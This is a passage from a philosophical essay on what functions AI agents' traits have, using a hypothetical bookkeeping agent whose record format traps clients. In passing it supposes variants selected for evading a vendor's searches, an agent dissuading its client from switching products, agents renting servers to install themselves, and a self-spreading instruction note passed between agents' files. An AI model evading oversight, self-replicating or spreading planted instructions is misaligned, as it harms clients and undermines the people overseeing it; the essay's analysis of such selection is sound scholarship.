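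A vendor could find out which of these is true. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes the equivalent experiment on hearts, which would be to prevent the pumping but keep the noise, and then to muffle the noise but keep the pumping. The vendor could give some clients a free export tool, so that their agents stayed fast but became easy to leave, and slow the agents down for others. It shouldn't announce the export tool, since that might prompt clients to look around. A further group would get the ordinary format with nothing else deliberately changed. With the renewal rates used earlier, the simplest results would be:

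| What the client gets | If the format's hold keeps clients | If the format's speed keeps clients | If the separate invoice feature keeps clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odd format as sold | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The odd format with an export tool | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| The odd format, slowed down | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| The ordinary format | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The format is a hitchhiker if renewals stay at 95% when only the format changes. But if renewals fall, the vendor needs the other two groups to learn which effect of the format was responsible. With 100 clients in each group, the vendor would clearly see a gap between 80% and 95% about nine times in ten. Rates in between could mean that both effects matter, in which case the format could have two functions.

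Removing a trait can also mislead. Schwartz describes researchers who disabled the gene *Syk* in mice to study its part in producing immune cells. Most of the mice died before or soon after birth, apparently because the gene also matters for blood vessels. Similarly, a vendor who removed the odd format might lose clients because the tax reports stopped working.

These experiments would show what keeps clients now. Because the format's function depends on why clients stayed in the past, the vendor would need old records, such as renewal rates before and after an update that changed only the speed.

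Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini raise a deeper objection in *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argue that if two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one natural selection favored, because selection has no mind to tell them apart. Sober replies that they accept the same distinction elsewhere. Somebody who gets tipsy on scotch and ice can try each separately to find the cause, but the scotch was the cause whether or not anyone ran the test. "Selection for" is also a claim about causes, so the format could have the function of keeping clients even if nobody had ever separated that effect from its speed.

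The distinction is less helpful when the effects form a chain. The format makes records hard to move, which keeps clients, which brings in fees, which pay for more copies. Each effect helped the format spread. In *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, Artiga (2011) recounts a dispute among philosophers over whether Sober's distinction can settle a similar problem about what mental states represent. One solution is to choose the nearest effect, the one the trait produces more or less by itself. On that view, the format is, strictly speaking, for making records hard to move, and saying it is for keeping clients is shorthand.

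### Does a function require copying?

An agent can work for the same client for years without anyone copying it. Millikan's definition requires copying, so those years don't directly give the agent's traits new functions. Garson's generalized selected-effects theory drops this requirement and defines a trait's function as whatever the trait did that caused it to be copied more or kept longer than its rivals within a population.

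Garson's main example is the brain, where connections between nerve cells compete without reproducing. If a kitten can't see through one eye from birth, within months most cells in its visual cortex respond only to the other eye. But if neither eye can see, the cells don't lose their connections in this way, so disuse alone can't explain the loss in the first kitten. The active connections must have driven out the idle ones, and Garson concludes that the surviving connections now have the function of carrying signals from the good eye.

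Learning by trial and error is similar. An infant may discover that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a soft one and come to cry that way more often. Each cry is hardly a copy of the last, yet the cry's effect explains why the habit persists, and the cry can fail to have that effect. Garson argues that requiring copying is arbitrary, and that anyone who accepts selected-effects theory for reasons like these should accept them here too.

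Garson's and Millikan's theories have different implications for GPT-4o, the chat model that OpenAI restored after users campaigned for it. If OpenAI kept the model because of its warmth, on Garson's theory the warmth may have acquired the function of keeping users attached. One such event could be enough, since Garson thinks a single nerve cell acquires a function when it outlasts another because of something it does. On Millikan's theory, restoring the model gave the warmth no direct function, because doing so produced no copies.

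Millikan can deal with some of these cases indirectly. Natural selection produced the brain's mechanism for strengthening successful connections, so the connections can derive their functions from that mechanism. Roloff defends this approach in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. For AI agents, it could give different answers from Garson's theory. Suppose an agent tries several wordings for its reminders and keeps those that lead clients to renew. On Garson's theory, a wording that survives has the function of securing renewals. On Millikan's, its function depends on what the agent's ability to learn is for. If that ability is for helping clients file their taxes on time, a wording that merely flatters them into renewing isn't performing its function.

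*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the training that produces a model to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to evolution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that it is unclear whether models undergo the relevant kind of selection during training.

In another of Garson's examples, some connections in the brain grow stronger simply because the cells on either side are active together. No other connection loses out, so Garson thinks this creates no new functions. Much of a language model's training looks similar, since it repeatedly adjusts one network to reduce its errors. But when developers have a model write several answers and reinforce the ones people prefer, the process is closer to trial and error. Even before the model reached a customer, then, a habit of flattery could have the function of winning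 approval.

### Rocks on a beach

If an effect counts as a function whenever it helps a thing last longer, we may have to assign functions to things that don't seem to have any. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, so hardness explains why those rocks are still there. But it would be odd to say that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a crumbling rock is malfunctioning.

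Garson answered that selection happens in populations, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, and that rocks scattered on a beach don't do this. Neander suggested a pile of rocks instead, in which hard rocks grind down soft ones. Garson replied that each member of a population affects many others, not just its neighbors. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives a score of 0.4. Ten agents competing for the same clients would score 1, because every pair competes.

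Critics soon came up with cases in which rocks pass this test. Conley (2020), reviewing Garson's *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, imagined a machine that shakes rocks until nearly all have collided. Peter Schulte imagined rocks smashing together as they rolled down a mountain. Roloff pointed out that in a pile of three rocks, each may touch the other two.

Schulte proposed that members of a population must compete, meaning that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. Rocks don't compete in this sense, because a rock that grinds down its neighbor gains nothing and wears itself away too. In 2024 Garson adopted much of this idea, but objected that an animal that fouls a pool as it drinks harms others while helping itself, yet isn't competing with them. Garson now defines a population as individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because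 each one's use of a shared resource affects the others' ability to use it. This effect can be helpful or harmful.

Bookkeeping agents meet this definition when clients are scarce, because a client who stays with one agent is lost to the rest. But in a new market, there might be more clients than vendors could serve. The odd format could still spread, because its agents would lose fewer clients. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, makes this objection with Lewontin's example of bacteria in plentiful broth. On Garson's definition, the format would have no function until clients ran short, and it is hard to see why its function should depend on that.

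The phrase "of the same type" also raises a problem. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* examines organisms that would acquire functions by competing with other species. Agents also have competitors of another kind, human bookkeepers. If the odd format helped agents replace people, Garson would have to decide whether an agent and a person are bookkeepers of the same type.

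Bourrat would accept that the rocks have functions, but weak and uninteresting ones, because things that only last can't build up anything as complex as a heart. Bourrat suggests measuring how much of a function a trait has by how far selection has changed the population, using the Price equation. Requiring copying again wouldn't remove the problem. Garson cites the philosopher Mark Bedau's argument that clay crystals can undergo a kind of natural selection by splitting, although a crystal that fails to split isn't malfunctioning.

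Roloff still thinks copying makes an important difference. Without it, a trait can gain a larger share of a population only when other individuals disappear. If one of ten agents has the odd format and five of the others shut down, the format's share rises from 10% to 20%, but still only one agent has it. The whole agent also lasts, including its British spelling. Being kept explains why this agent is still here, whereas copying can explain why agents generally have one trait instead of another. Roloff concludes that functions acquired by lasting are marginal cases at best.

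Roloff accepts that the point about whole agents doesn't rule out functions in an uncopied agent. A vendor could change that agent's format and see whether the client still stayed. The point about spreading is stronger, because a trait that nobody copies can't become the starting point for later improvements in other agents. But the dispute matters little for the bookkeeping market as a whole, where vendors copy the agents that clients keep.

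### When functions begin and lapse

When the first agent with the odd format starts work, the format has no function because it has no history of selection. This is so even if the format is certain to keep clients. On Garson's theory, the format could acquire a function while the agent is still serving its first client, if the agent outlasts a rival because of it. On the older theories, the format can't have a function until the agent has been copied.

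None of the definitions specifies how many rounds of copying it takes for an effect to become a function, but the bookkeeping example suggests a way to think about it. Without its advantage, the format would have stayed at 10% of the market. After one year it has nearly 12%, so in a market of constant size, about one in seven agents using the format is there because the format helps retain clients. After thirteen years, the proportion is about four in five. The same rise could happen by luck in a small market, and then the format would have no function, however common it became.

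Functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which started as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy as people changed how they used and developed it. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, long before any animal flew with them. Partly for this reason, Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths proposed a "modern history" view in the early 1990s, on which only recent selection determines a function. If the odd format spread at first because it saved storage space, and later because clients couldn't easily leave, then on this view its present function would be to keep clients.

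On the modern history view, the format loses this function some time after a converter makes it easy to leave, and becomes vestigial, like the eyes of a naked mole rat. Godfrey-Smith doesn't specify what counts as recent. Griffiths defines it as roughly the time in which a useless trait would have noticeably declined, given how often variants without it arise. If updates removed the format from 5% of copies in each round, a useless format would lose half its share in about fourteen rounds, which would take fourteen years with annual contracts and fourteen months with monthly ones.

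Schwartz objects that this view has trouble with traits that become universal. Once every agent has the odd format, selection has no variation left to act on, even if clients still stay because of the format. Godfrey-Smith would have to say that the format eventually loses its function. Griffiths can avoid this in some cases by counting selection that would have occurred if variants had arisen at the usual rate. Accurate bookkeeping raises the same problem, because if all the agents have long kept equally accurate books, accuracy hasn't recently helped any of them beat a rival.

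Schwartz therefore separates the two requirements. Selection must at some time have favored the trait because of an effect, and that effect must recently have helped the trait's bearers. Buller prefers a weaker theory that gives selection a smaller role.

The theories agree that the format has the function of keeping clients if that effect has recently led vendors to copy it more than its competitors in a crowded market. They also agree that it lacks this function if it merely traveled with a faster invoice feature. They disagree about the following cases, taking Garson too to require recent selection:

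| Case | Millikan and Neander | Godfrey-Smith | Schwartz | Garson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The format keeps clients, but nobody has ever copied the agents | No direct function | No | No | Yes |
| The format spreads while there are more clients than agents can serve | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every agent has long had the format, and it still keeps clients | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| For years, a converter has made it easy to leave | Yes | No | No | No |

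Most of these philosophers had living things in mind. Godfrey-Smith's modern history definition requires the trait to be part of a "biologically real" system, and Garson says that failing to cover artifacts would not be an objection to the generalized theory. A bookkeeping agent is an artifact, and its designers decided what it was for before any client renewed.

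## Do designers' intentions or selection history fix what an agent is for?

A microwave oven is for heating food because engineers designed it to heat food, and most people would say a bookkeeping agent is for keeping books for the same reason. Philosophers call this view intentionalism. Karen Neander explained the heart's function by natural selection, but she was an intentionalist about artifacts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she held that a designer gives an artifact a function immediately, by choosing it for an effect the designer believes or hopes it will have, so the artifact needs no history of copying. Someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a function in the same way.

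Intentionalism easily explains what new inventions are for. The first zipper was for joining two edges of cloth before anyone had copied it, and a prototype that jammed would have had the same purpose. Intentionalism also covers things that can never work. An amulet against the evil eye is for protecting its wearer, though no amulet has ever done so. Likewise, an agent that a vendor built to predict tax audits would be for predicting them, even if it did no better than chance.

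But makers can be wrong about what their inventions will be for. Eaton (2020) points out in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that Edison expected people to use the phonograph for dictation, for teaching public speaking and for preserving the last words of the dying. Music was almost an afterthought, and Edison resisted it for years. An intentionalist can reply that later makers and users wanted music, and that their intentions count too.

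Effects that nobody intends are harder to accommodate. The sociologist Robert Merton called some of these "latent functions". Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's sense of identity, although no member consciously wants it to.

Eaton also argues that transferring a maker's goals into a lifeless object would take something like magic. This argument is less convincing, because a history of selection isn't inside the object either. If a heart's function can depend on facts about earlier hearts, a hammer's function could depend on facts about its maker.

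### Functions from copying

Eaton thinks artifacts get their functions much as hearts do. People produce variants, copy the ones that do something they value, and drop the others. For example, the table fork developed from two-pronged carving and serving forks, and makers added tines because the extra tines made it easier to lift food to the mouth. Using a fork only to scrub pots doesn't change what it is for, since nobody makes forks for that reason. How often people use a thing for its purpose doesn't matter either. Eaton cites a survey that found that only one paper clip in ten ever holds papers together.

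Eaton links the functions of hearts to those of forks through "living artifacts", plants and animals that people have shaped by breeding. Breeders originally favored long ears in basset hounds because the ears trapped scent when the dogs tracked small game. Few Americans hunt with bassets now, but breeders keep the ears long because people find them cute, so the ears' function has changed even though their shape hasn't. If breeding can give a dog's ears a function, copying can presumably do the same for a fork or a bookkeeping configuration.

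Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, argues that domesticated plants and animals have biological and cultural functions at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sperber thinks a seedless grape still does what fruit evolved to do, which is to attract animals that spread the plant, even though it can't grow into a vine. People like eating seedless grapes, so growers propagate the vines without seeds.

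Accurate bookkeeping both helps the client and leads vendors to copy the configuration. The odd record format also leads vendors to copy the configuration, because it makes it hard for clients to leave, but it doesn't benefit those clients.

Sperber also doubts that there is a useful line between artifacts and natural things. Preston (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Artifact Problem*, arguing that there are several legitimate concepts of an artifact, just as biologists have several concepts of a species. So the fact that an agent is an artifact isn't enough to settle what it is for.

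In earlier work, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Preston also questioned whether designers' intentions come first. People intend to make plates because they live among plates, so a culture reproduces the intention along with the object. A developer might likewise choose the odd record format simply because most bookkeeping agents already use it, in which case the intention would partly result from the format's success.

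### Derived functions

Ruth Millikan's theory allows for both sources of function. Besides the direct functions that come from a history of copying, a thing can have derived functions, which come from whatever produced it. Roloff explains these with Millikan's example of honeybees. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form guides other bees to it. The mechanism that produces the dance has a series of evolved functions:

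1. It produces a dance that matches the position of the nectar.
2. By doing this, it makes other bees fly there.
3. By doing that, it brings in nectar.

A bee dance might direct bees to a spot that no earlier dance indicated. Its function is still to send them there, because that is the next thing its producer is supposed to achieve by making it. A product has only the functions that its producer carries out through it.

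Millikan similarly treats human intentions as having the evolved function of bringing about what people intend. An artifact therefore derives a function from its maker's purpose. A can opener with a completely new design is for opening cans, even if it doesn't work. If it works and people copy it for that reason, the copies also have this function directly.

An artifact's derived and direct functions usually coincide, but they can differ. Suppose the designers of the odd format wanted it only to store accurate books. In the first agent that uses it, the format has that as its derived function. After vendors have copied the format for years because clients stay, it also has the direct function of keeping clients, and it can perform both functions at once.

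Whether a change counts as a repair can depend on which of the two functions is used to judge it. If an update let any program read the records, the format would no longer do what it was selected for, but it would still do what its designers intended. Restoring the old version would repair the format by the standard of selection, but would be a needless change by the designers' standard.

Artiga also combines intention and copying, but treats them as two aspects of a single kind of function. Either one is enough for a marginal function, and a paradigm case has both. Hammers have both, since people make them to drive nails and copy them because they drive nails. The amulet and the totem pole are marginal cases because the amulet has only the intention and the totem pole only the copying.

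Artiga holds that a person's intention can give an object a function only if the person has some control over the object. Nobody can turn the Eiffel Tower into a bird's nest by deciding it is one. But deliberately leaving something alone can be enough. If you let plants grow in your garden because your neighbor is allergic to them, annoying your neighbor becomes one of the plants' functions. By the same reasoning, a vendor could give the odd format a function just by choosing not to remove it.

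### Can training give functions to parts nobody designed?

A language model's inner workings emerge during training; engineers don't write them by hand. Some philosophers think training can confer functions, as evolution and learning do.

They mainly want to know what a model's internal states represent, and they explain this by the states' functions. Suppose a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce because it carried information about flies. On this theory, the pattern has the function of carrying that information in today's frogs, and so it represents flies. Similarly, if training favors a state in a model because it carries information about something, the state acquires the function of representing that thing. Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, attributes this approach to Butlin (2023), to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to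 Goldstein and Levinstein (2024).

Training and the market could give the same habit different functions. A model rewarded for brevity in training might fill its notes with its own abbreviations. On this view, the abbreviations are for saving words. If clients later stay with the agent because other agents find their records hard to read, and vendors copy the agent because its clients stay, the abbreviations also come to be for keeping clients.

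Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that theories linking function to meaning gained credibility from animals without language, which evolved to feed and flee, and that they lose their explanatory force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. If so, we can't infer from a model's training that its states represent things in the world. But the abbreviations could still have the function of saving words, since that function doesn't depend on what they mean.

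Intentionalists have a different problem with trained networks. If engineers don't know what a part of a network does, it's hard to see how they could have intended it to do that. According to Williams, Hurshman (2024) concludes that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions.

Williams disagrees, in a paper listed in the *programme draft* for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's July 2026 conference. The paper's main example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals helped by forming the plates. Williams therefore argues that forming the plates was the minerals' function.

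Williams calls functions of this kind "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing F if people design, deploy or use it to do F. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F. So a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions is for answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word. If one part of its network helps it answer them by keeping track of dates, that part is for keeping track of dates, even if no engineer knows it exists.

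According to Williams, a broken component that contributes nothing can still malfunction, because it fails to make its characteristic contribution. For a model that runs in a million copies, the working copies show what that contribution is. It is less clear how to identify the characteristic contribution of a component that has never worked anywhere.

Williams prefers deployment functions partly because researchers who study the inside of a model usually want to predict its failures and make it more useful, so what a component does for today's users matters more to them than what training once rewarded. That seems right for an engineer fixing a bookkeeping agent. But explaining why half the agents on the market store their records strangely requires looking at the agents' past, because what clients use them for today doesn't account for it.

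### Four versions of the record format

The theories are easiest to compare if we vary what people know and want while keeping the format's effect the same.

In the first version, the designers invent the format to trap clients. In the second, they choose it to save storage, but an analyst later notices that clients who use it rarely leave, and the vendor keeps the format for that reason. In the third, software ranks the configurations by renewals and copies the best ones, and nobody connects the format with renewals.

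In the fourth, the vendor has promised that clients can leave whenever they like, and it removes any hard-to-move format it finds. However, it still copies the agents with the most renewals, and variants of the format that look ordinary keep spreading because the vendor rarely catches them.

Here is whether keeping clients would be a function of the format on each theory:

| Theory | Designed in | Noticed and kept | Unnoticed | Opposed by the vendor |
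|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions alone | Yes, immediately | Yes | No | No |
| Selection history alone | Only after vendors have copied it because of this effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Millikan | Yes, derived at first and later direct as well | Yes, both | Yes, direct | Yes, direct |
| Artiga | Marginal at first, later a paradigm case | Paradigm case | Marginal | Marginal |
| Deployment functions | Yes | Yes | Yes for the vendor's purposes, no for the clients' | No |

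Once the format has spread in either of the first two versions, all the theories imply that it is for keeping clients. The intention and the selection would each give it that purpose, so we can't tell from these versions which one is responsible.

A secret trap might be an exception under one intentionalist theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artifact's function to a plan for its use, which designers pass on to users. The plan that clients receive would presumably not mention that the format is there to stop them from leaving, so the trap might have a function only for the vendor's staff, if they have a plan that includes it.

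The unnoticed format is a better test, since nobody intends it to keep clients. A pure intentionalist has to call this effect a side effect, even if it explains much of the market. But on Williams's theory, human purposes could still be involved. The vendor deploys its agents to earn fees, and the format contributes to this by keeping clients, just as the plates contributed to the concrete's durability. It doesn't matter that the vendor is unaware of this. Clients, however, deploy the agent to keep accurate books, and the format's effect on whether they stay doesn't contribute to that.

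In the fourth version, this way of bringing in the vendor's purposes no longer works. The vendor wants clients to stay only if they choose to, yet the format spreads because it traps them. The vendor's own searches also select for variants that look ordinary, because those survive. On a selection-based theory, looking ordinary therefore has the function of escaping the searches. That function can't come from the vendor's intentions, because the vendor was trying to find these variants.

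The same thing happens on farms. Barnyard grass is a weed that grows among rice, and some of it has come to look very much like rice. Farmers who weeded by hand pulled up the plants they could recognize and left the ones that resembled the crop, so they selected, against their own purposes, for weeds that were harder to spot.

Eaton's theory is harder to apply here than the table suggests. Under the general definition, which Eaton takes from biology, what a trait is for depends only on which effect explains why the trait is there. But Eaton also says an artifact succeeds when some members of a society value what it does. In the fourth version, neither the vendor nor its clients value the format's hold. It seems better to drop the requirement that somebody value the effect, since the definition doesn't need it and keeping it would leave the format's spread unexplained.

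An intentionalist could accept all this and say that the format has become a kind of weed, with its own functions that are not functions of the agent as a product. That would be reasonable, but the intentionalist would then be conceding that selection can produce a function that no designer or vendor intended.

### Is a buyer's choice an intention?

Even in the fourth version, people decide whether to renew. So one might object that market selection always depends on human purposes, since each renewal is intentional and the format spreads only because people choose agents that have it.

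The objection is right that nothing would spread without the clients' decisions, but people don't intend everything that influences their choices. Suppose a firm renews because moving its records out of the agent's format would be too much trouble. The firm knows this is why it renews, yet it doesn't want the agent for that reason and would be glad if the records became easy to move. Similarly, a shopkeeper who deliberately pays protection money helps keep the racket going, but that isn't the shopkeeper's aim.

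Buyers can also select for an effect they don't know about. Suppose a firm tries out a rival agent for a month. The rival makes errors in the accounts because it misreads the format that the firm's present agent used for the old records. The firm concludes that its present agent is the better bookkeeper and keeps it for that reason. If many firms make the same mistake, the format will spread because it makes rivals look incompetent.

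A vendor could find out how common this mistake is by telling some clients about the format without making it any easier to leave. Clients that stay because moving is too much trouble would have no new reason to leave, but those that had misjudged a rival might try it again with properly converted records.

Early farmers selected for effects they didn't need to know about. *Unconscious Selection and the Evolution of Domesticated Plants* (Zohary, 2004) attributes this unconscious selection to moving plants from wild habitats to fields.

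Seed World's *Anthropogenic Seed Dispersal* describes how this worked at harvest. Some plants had a brittle rachis, the part of the stalk that holds the seeds, so their seeds fell to the ground. Plants with a tougher rachis kept their seeds, which people gathered and saved for the following year. Tough stalks could therefore spread even if the farmers only wanted food and never compared stalks.

The objector might answer that the farmers would have approved of tougher stalks if they had thought about it. Perhaps an effect is a function when the people choosing would endorse it if they understood it. This would cover both the stalks and accurate bookkeeping. But a format that trapped clients or misled them about its rivals would spread even though most clients wouldn't endorse it. We could use this theory to identify the effects people would want an agent to have, but not to explain why it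 has effects they wouldn't want.

Clients' needs still determine which agents succeed, much as the tastes of bees determine which flowers do. A flower's scent attracts bees looking for food, but the scent's function is to get the flower's pollen carried to other flowers.

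## Would the function belong to the agent, the model or the company?

A flower's scent serves the plant, but it is less clear whom the odd record format serves. When a client renews, a particular agent keeps working and both the vendor and the model's developer earn money, but the vendor copies only the configuration.

On selected-effects theory, a trait has its function for whatever selection favored because of it. There are at least six candidates:

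| Candidate | What people or programs copy | What varies | What the next one inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running agent | Usually nothing, though a vendor may copy its memory | What it has learned about its client | The memory, if somebody copies it |
| A saved configuration | The instructions, tool settings and memory layout | The record format, the wording, the tools | Nearly everything, apart from updates |
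| A model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | The whole file | Nothing between exact copies, a lot between versions | Everything |
| A family of models | No single thing, since developers train each new version | Data, size and training methods | Designs, data and sometimes weights |
| A persona or prompt | A text | Wording and themes | Part of its character, depending on the model that runs it |
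| The vendor | Usually nothing, though rivals may imitate it | Prices, contracts and working habits | Whatever habits the imitators adopt |

In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) counts something as a unit of selection if things of that kind meet Lewontin's conditions. The same test applies to genes, organisms, groups, artifacts and ideas.

Saved configurations easily pass this test. If all the bookkeeping agents run the same model, the weights fail it, because they don't vary and so can't explain why only some agents keep their clients. The weights would become a serious candidate if some vendors used a model that tended to invent odd formats and others used one that didn't.

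### Reproduction with borrowed machinery

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains the machinery that copies it. A collective reproducer, such as a human being, is made of parts that can themselves reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer depends on machinery outside itself. The main examples are genes and viruses, which a cell has to copy.

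Today's AI agents are scaffolded reproducers, because a configuration can't do anything until a vendor's staff or software copies it and a computer runs it. This makes them a lot like viruses. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith notes that a retrovirus such as HIV passes its form to its offspring but, except by accident, none of its material. The infected cell makes the genetic material and protein coat of each new virus particle. Copying a configuration to another server likewise reproduces a pattern without moving any material from the original.

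This dependence need not prevent an agent from having functions of its own, since viruses depend on cells and still have functions. Retroviruses carry an enzyme that copies their genes into the cell's DNA, and biologists readily say what the enzyme is for, although it would achieve nothing without a cell. A trait's function depends only on its history, as *Functions and populations* emphasizes, and copying by somebody else counts as part of that history. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* similarly argues that a genome assembled in a laboratory belongs to the lineage of the genome it was modeled on, because laboratory assembly is a form of scaffolded reproduction.

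The personas that spread through their users' posts are a harder case. Pasting a "seed" into a chatbot changes how that chatbot behaves without creating a new one. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, similarly make existing proteins of the same kind take on their shape. Godfrey-Smith considers prions a very dubious case of reproduction. Posting a seed does copy its text, though, so if a phrase in the seed makes people want to post it, that could be the phrase's function.

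Dependence on outside machinery can also change over time. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that they are now at various points between simple and scaffolded reproduction. An agent that learned to rent servers and install itself would instead become less dependent on outside machinery. It would be harder to stop, but its record format would have the same function as before.

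### Drexler's objection

The engineer Eric Drexler would object that agents are the wrong things to look at. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive. Training keeps the parameters that reduce errors, and researchers keep the designs that learn efficiently, but no one is optimizing for a system's own persistence.

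Drexler points to other differences from biology. An organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing more to evolution, but even a poor intermediate version of a model can help training find a better one. Research groups also adopt each other's inventions, while bats will never acquire the wings of birds. An AI system may also consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, leaving no lasting individual for selection to favor.

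This is a good description of how developers make models, but a worse one of what happens afterward. A client who is unhappy with a bookkeeping agent has to keep or drop the whole agent, and can't keep its parameters but drop its record format. OpenAI also brought back GPT-4o as a whole, and the Spore.fun agents that missed their target had to delete themselves entirely. Drexler accepts that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes. He compares this to breeding domestic animals, and breeders also choose whole animals.

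Biologists faced a version of this problem long ago, because organisms pass on their genes but predators kill the whole organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the usual solution, which is to distinguish replicators (the things copied) from interactors (the things that deal with the environment, such as deer). Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux* adds a third role, the thing that accumulates adaptations over many rounds of selection. One thing can play all three roles, but it doesn't have to. In the bookkeeping market, the configuration is the replicator, the running agent is the interactor, and adaptations accumulate in the line of agents that share a configuration.

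Copying a file, as a vendor does, doesn't make it the level at which selection acts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) notes that biologists can describe selection at any level from the gene's point of view, so taking that view doesn't show which level selection is acting at.

Drexler's point about compound systems is stronger. Suppose the vendor builds a new agent for each client from a library of interchangeable parts, and rates each part by how often clients renew the agents that use it. No agent would have a successor, and the odd format would compete with other formats. Selection would then act on parts, as Drexler describes, but it could still favor a part that traps clients.

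His main conclusion, that the development of AI doesn't produce survival drives by default, still holds, because the record format can spread without agents having such drives. He also worries that selection for pleasing people could do great harm even without them.

### Does the lock-in serve the vendor?

The function could also belong to the vendor. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described firms as following routines, which are established ways of setting prices, hiring people and developing products. Firms with profitable routines expand and the others shrink, so the profitable routines come to account for more of the industry, even if no firm reproduces. Storing records in the odd format could be one of these routines. In that case, the format's function would be to keep clients for the vendor, and the agents would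 be equipment, like the tills in a shop.

The Price equation can divide the format's growth between the two levels. In an example with ten vendors of equal size, a tenth of all agents use the format. If one vendor uses it in every agent and the other nine never use it, all of the first year's gain (about 0.017, as before) comes from differences between vendors. If every vendor uses it in a tenth of its agents, all of the gain comes from differences within vendors.

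However, this division doesn't reveal the cause. Even in the first market, each client might stay because of its own agent's format, and the vendor's other agents might make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* quotes the biologists Heisler and Damuth, who used a statistical method to compare the influence of an individual's own traits with the influence of its group's traits. They stressed that the method can't establish causes by itself.

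It is also too easy to say that something exists because it benefits a company. The philosopher Jon Elster complained that social scientists often explained a practice by its benefit to some group without showing how the benefit kept the practice going. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster set five conditions for such an explanation. Applied to the record format and the vendor, they are:

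1. The format keeps clients.
2. Keeping clients benefits the vendor.
3. The people who produce the format don't intend this effect.
4. The vendor doesn't recognize the effect, or doesn't know that the format causes it.
5. The benefit keeps the format in use through a feedback loop that passes through the vendor.

If an analyst notices the effect and the vendor keeps the format for that reason, the fourth condition fails, and the explanation is simply that the vendor wanted to keep its clients. The fifth condition matters most when nobody notices the effect. Firms that sell accounting courses might also profit from a confusing format, but their profits don't explain the format if the firms do nothing to spread it.

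The vendor's profits may not explain the format's spread either. Suppose software copies whichever configurations have the most renewals, and a grant covers all the vendor's costs, so that renewals earn it nothing. The format would spread just as fast, because renewals drive the copying and the vendor's profit is a side effect. Profit does help explain the spread if vendors that use the format spend their extra fees on servers and advertising, and so place more agents than their rivals. The feedback loop then passes through the vendor, as Elster requires. On Garson's theory, the format could acquire a function for a vendor even if it only helped that vendor outlast its competitors.

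In many markets both loops would operate, and we could fairly say that the format keeps clients for both the agents and the vendor. To separate the loops, we need a trait that helps the agents and hurts the vendor, or the reverse. For example, an agent might talk its client out of moving to the vendor's newer, more profitable product. The client keeps the old agent, and software that counts only renewals copies that agent, while the vendor loses money. This habit has a function for the agents but not for the vendor.

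### When a part works against the whole

Biologists have found similar conflicts inside organisms. An animal usually has two versions of each gene and passes on each version to about half its offspring. A segregation distorter is a gene that gets into more than half by disrupting the production of sperm that carry the other version. Buller's *Etiological theories* describes a case in which such a gene can spread even though males that inherit two copies are sterile or die before they can breed.

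Disrupting the rival sperm explains why the gene survives, so under selected-effects theory this seems to be its function. Godfrey-Smith saw this as a problem in 1994, because biologists usually reserve the word "function" for helpful, constructive traits. He added the requirement that the trait contribute to the fitness of a larger system that contains it. Under this stricter theory, the distorter's disruption of rival sperm does not count as a function.

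The stricter theory wouldn't affect the record format, which helps the agents that contain it stay in use. But it hides the fact that the distorter's disruption is good for the gene and bad for the animal. It seems better to say that the disruption has a function for the gene but none for the animal. Some genetic elements even have rivals. In certain animals, an element called R1 appears to change the DNA around its insertion site in a way that keeps out another element, R2. This probably gives R1 more places to insert itself, whether or not the animal gains anything.

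An AI agent could contain something similar. Suppose agents exchange files, and one agent's memory contains a note with an instruction to include the note in every file it sends. The note wastes the agent's time, so vendors place 5% fewer copies of agents that carry it. But each of these agents also passes the note to others, enough to add 10% to the number of carriers each year. While the note is rare, the ratio of carriers to other agents changes each year by a factor of

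0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045,

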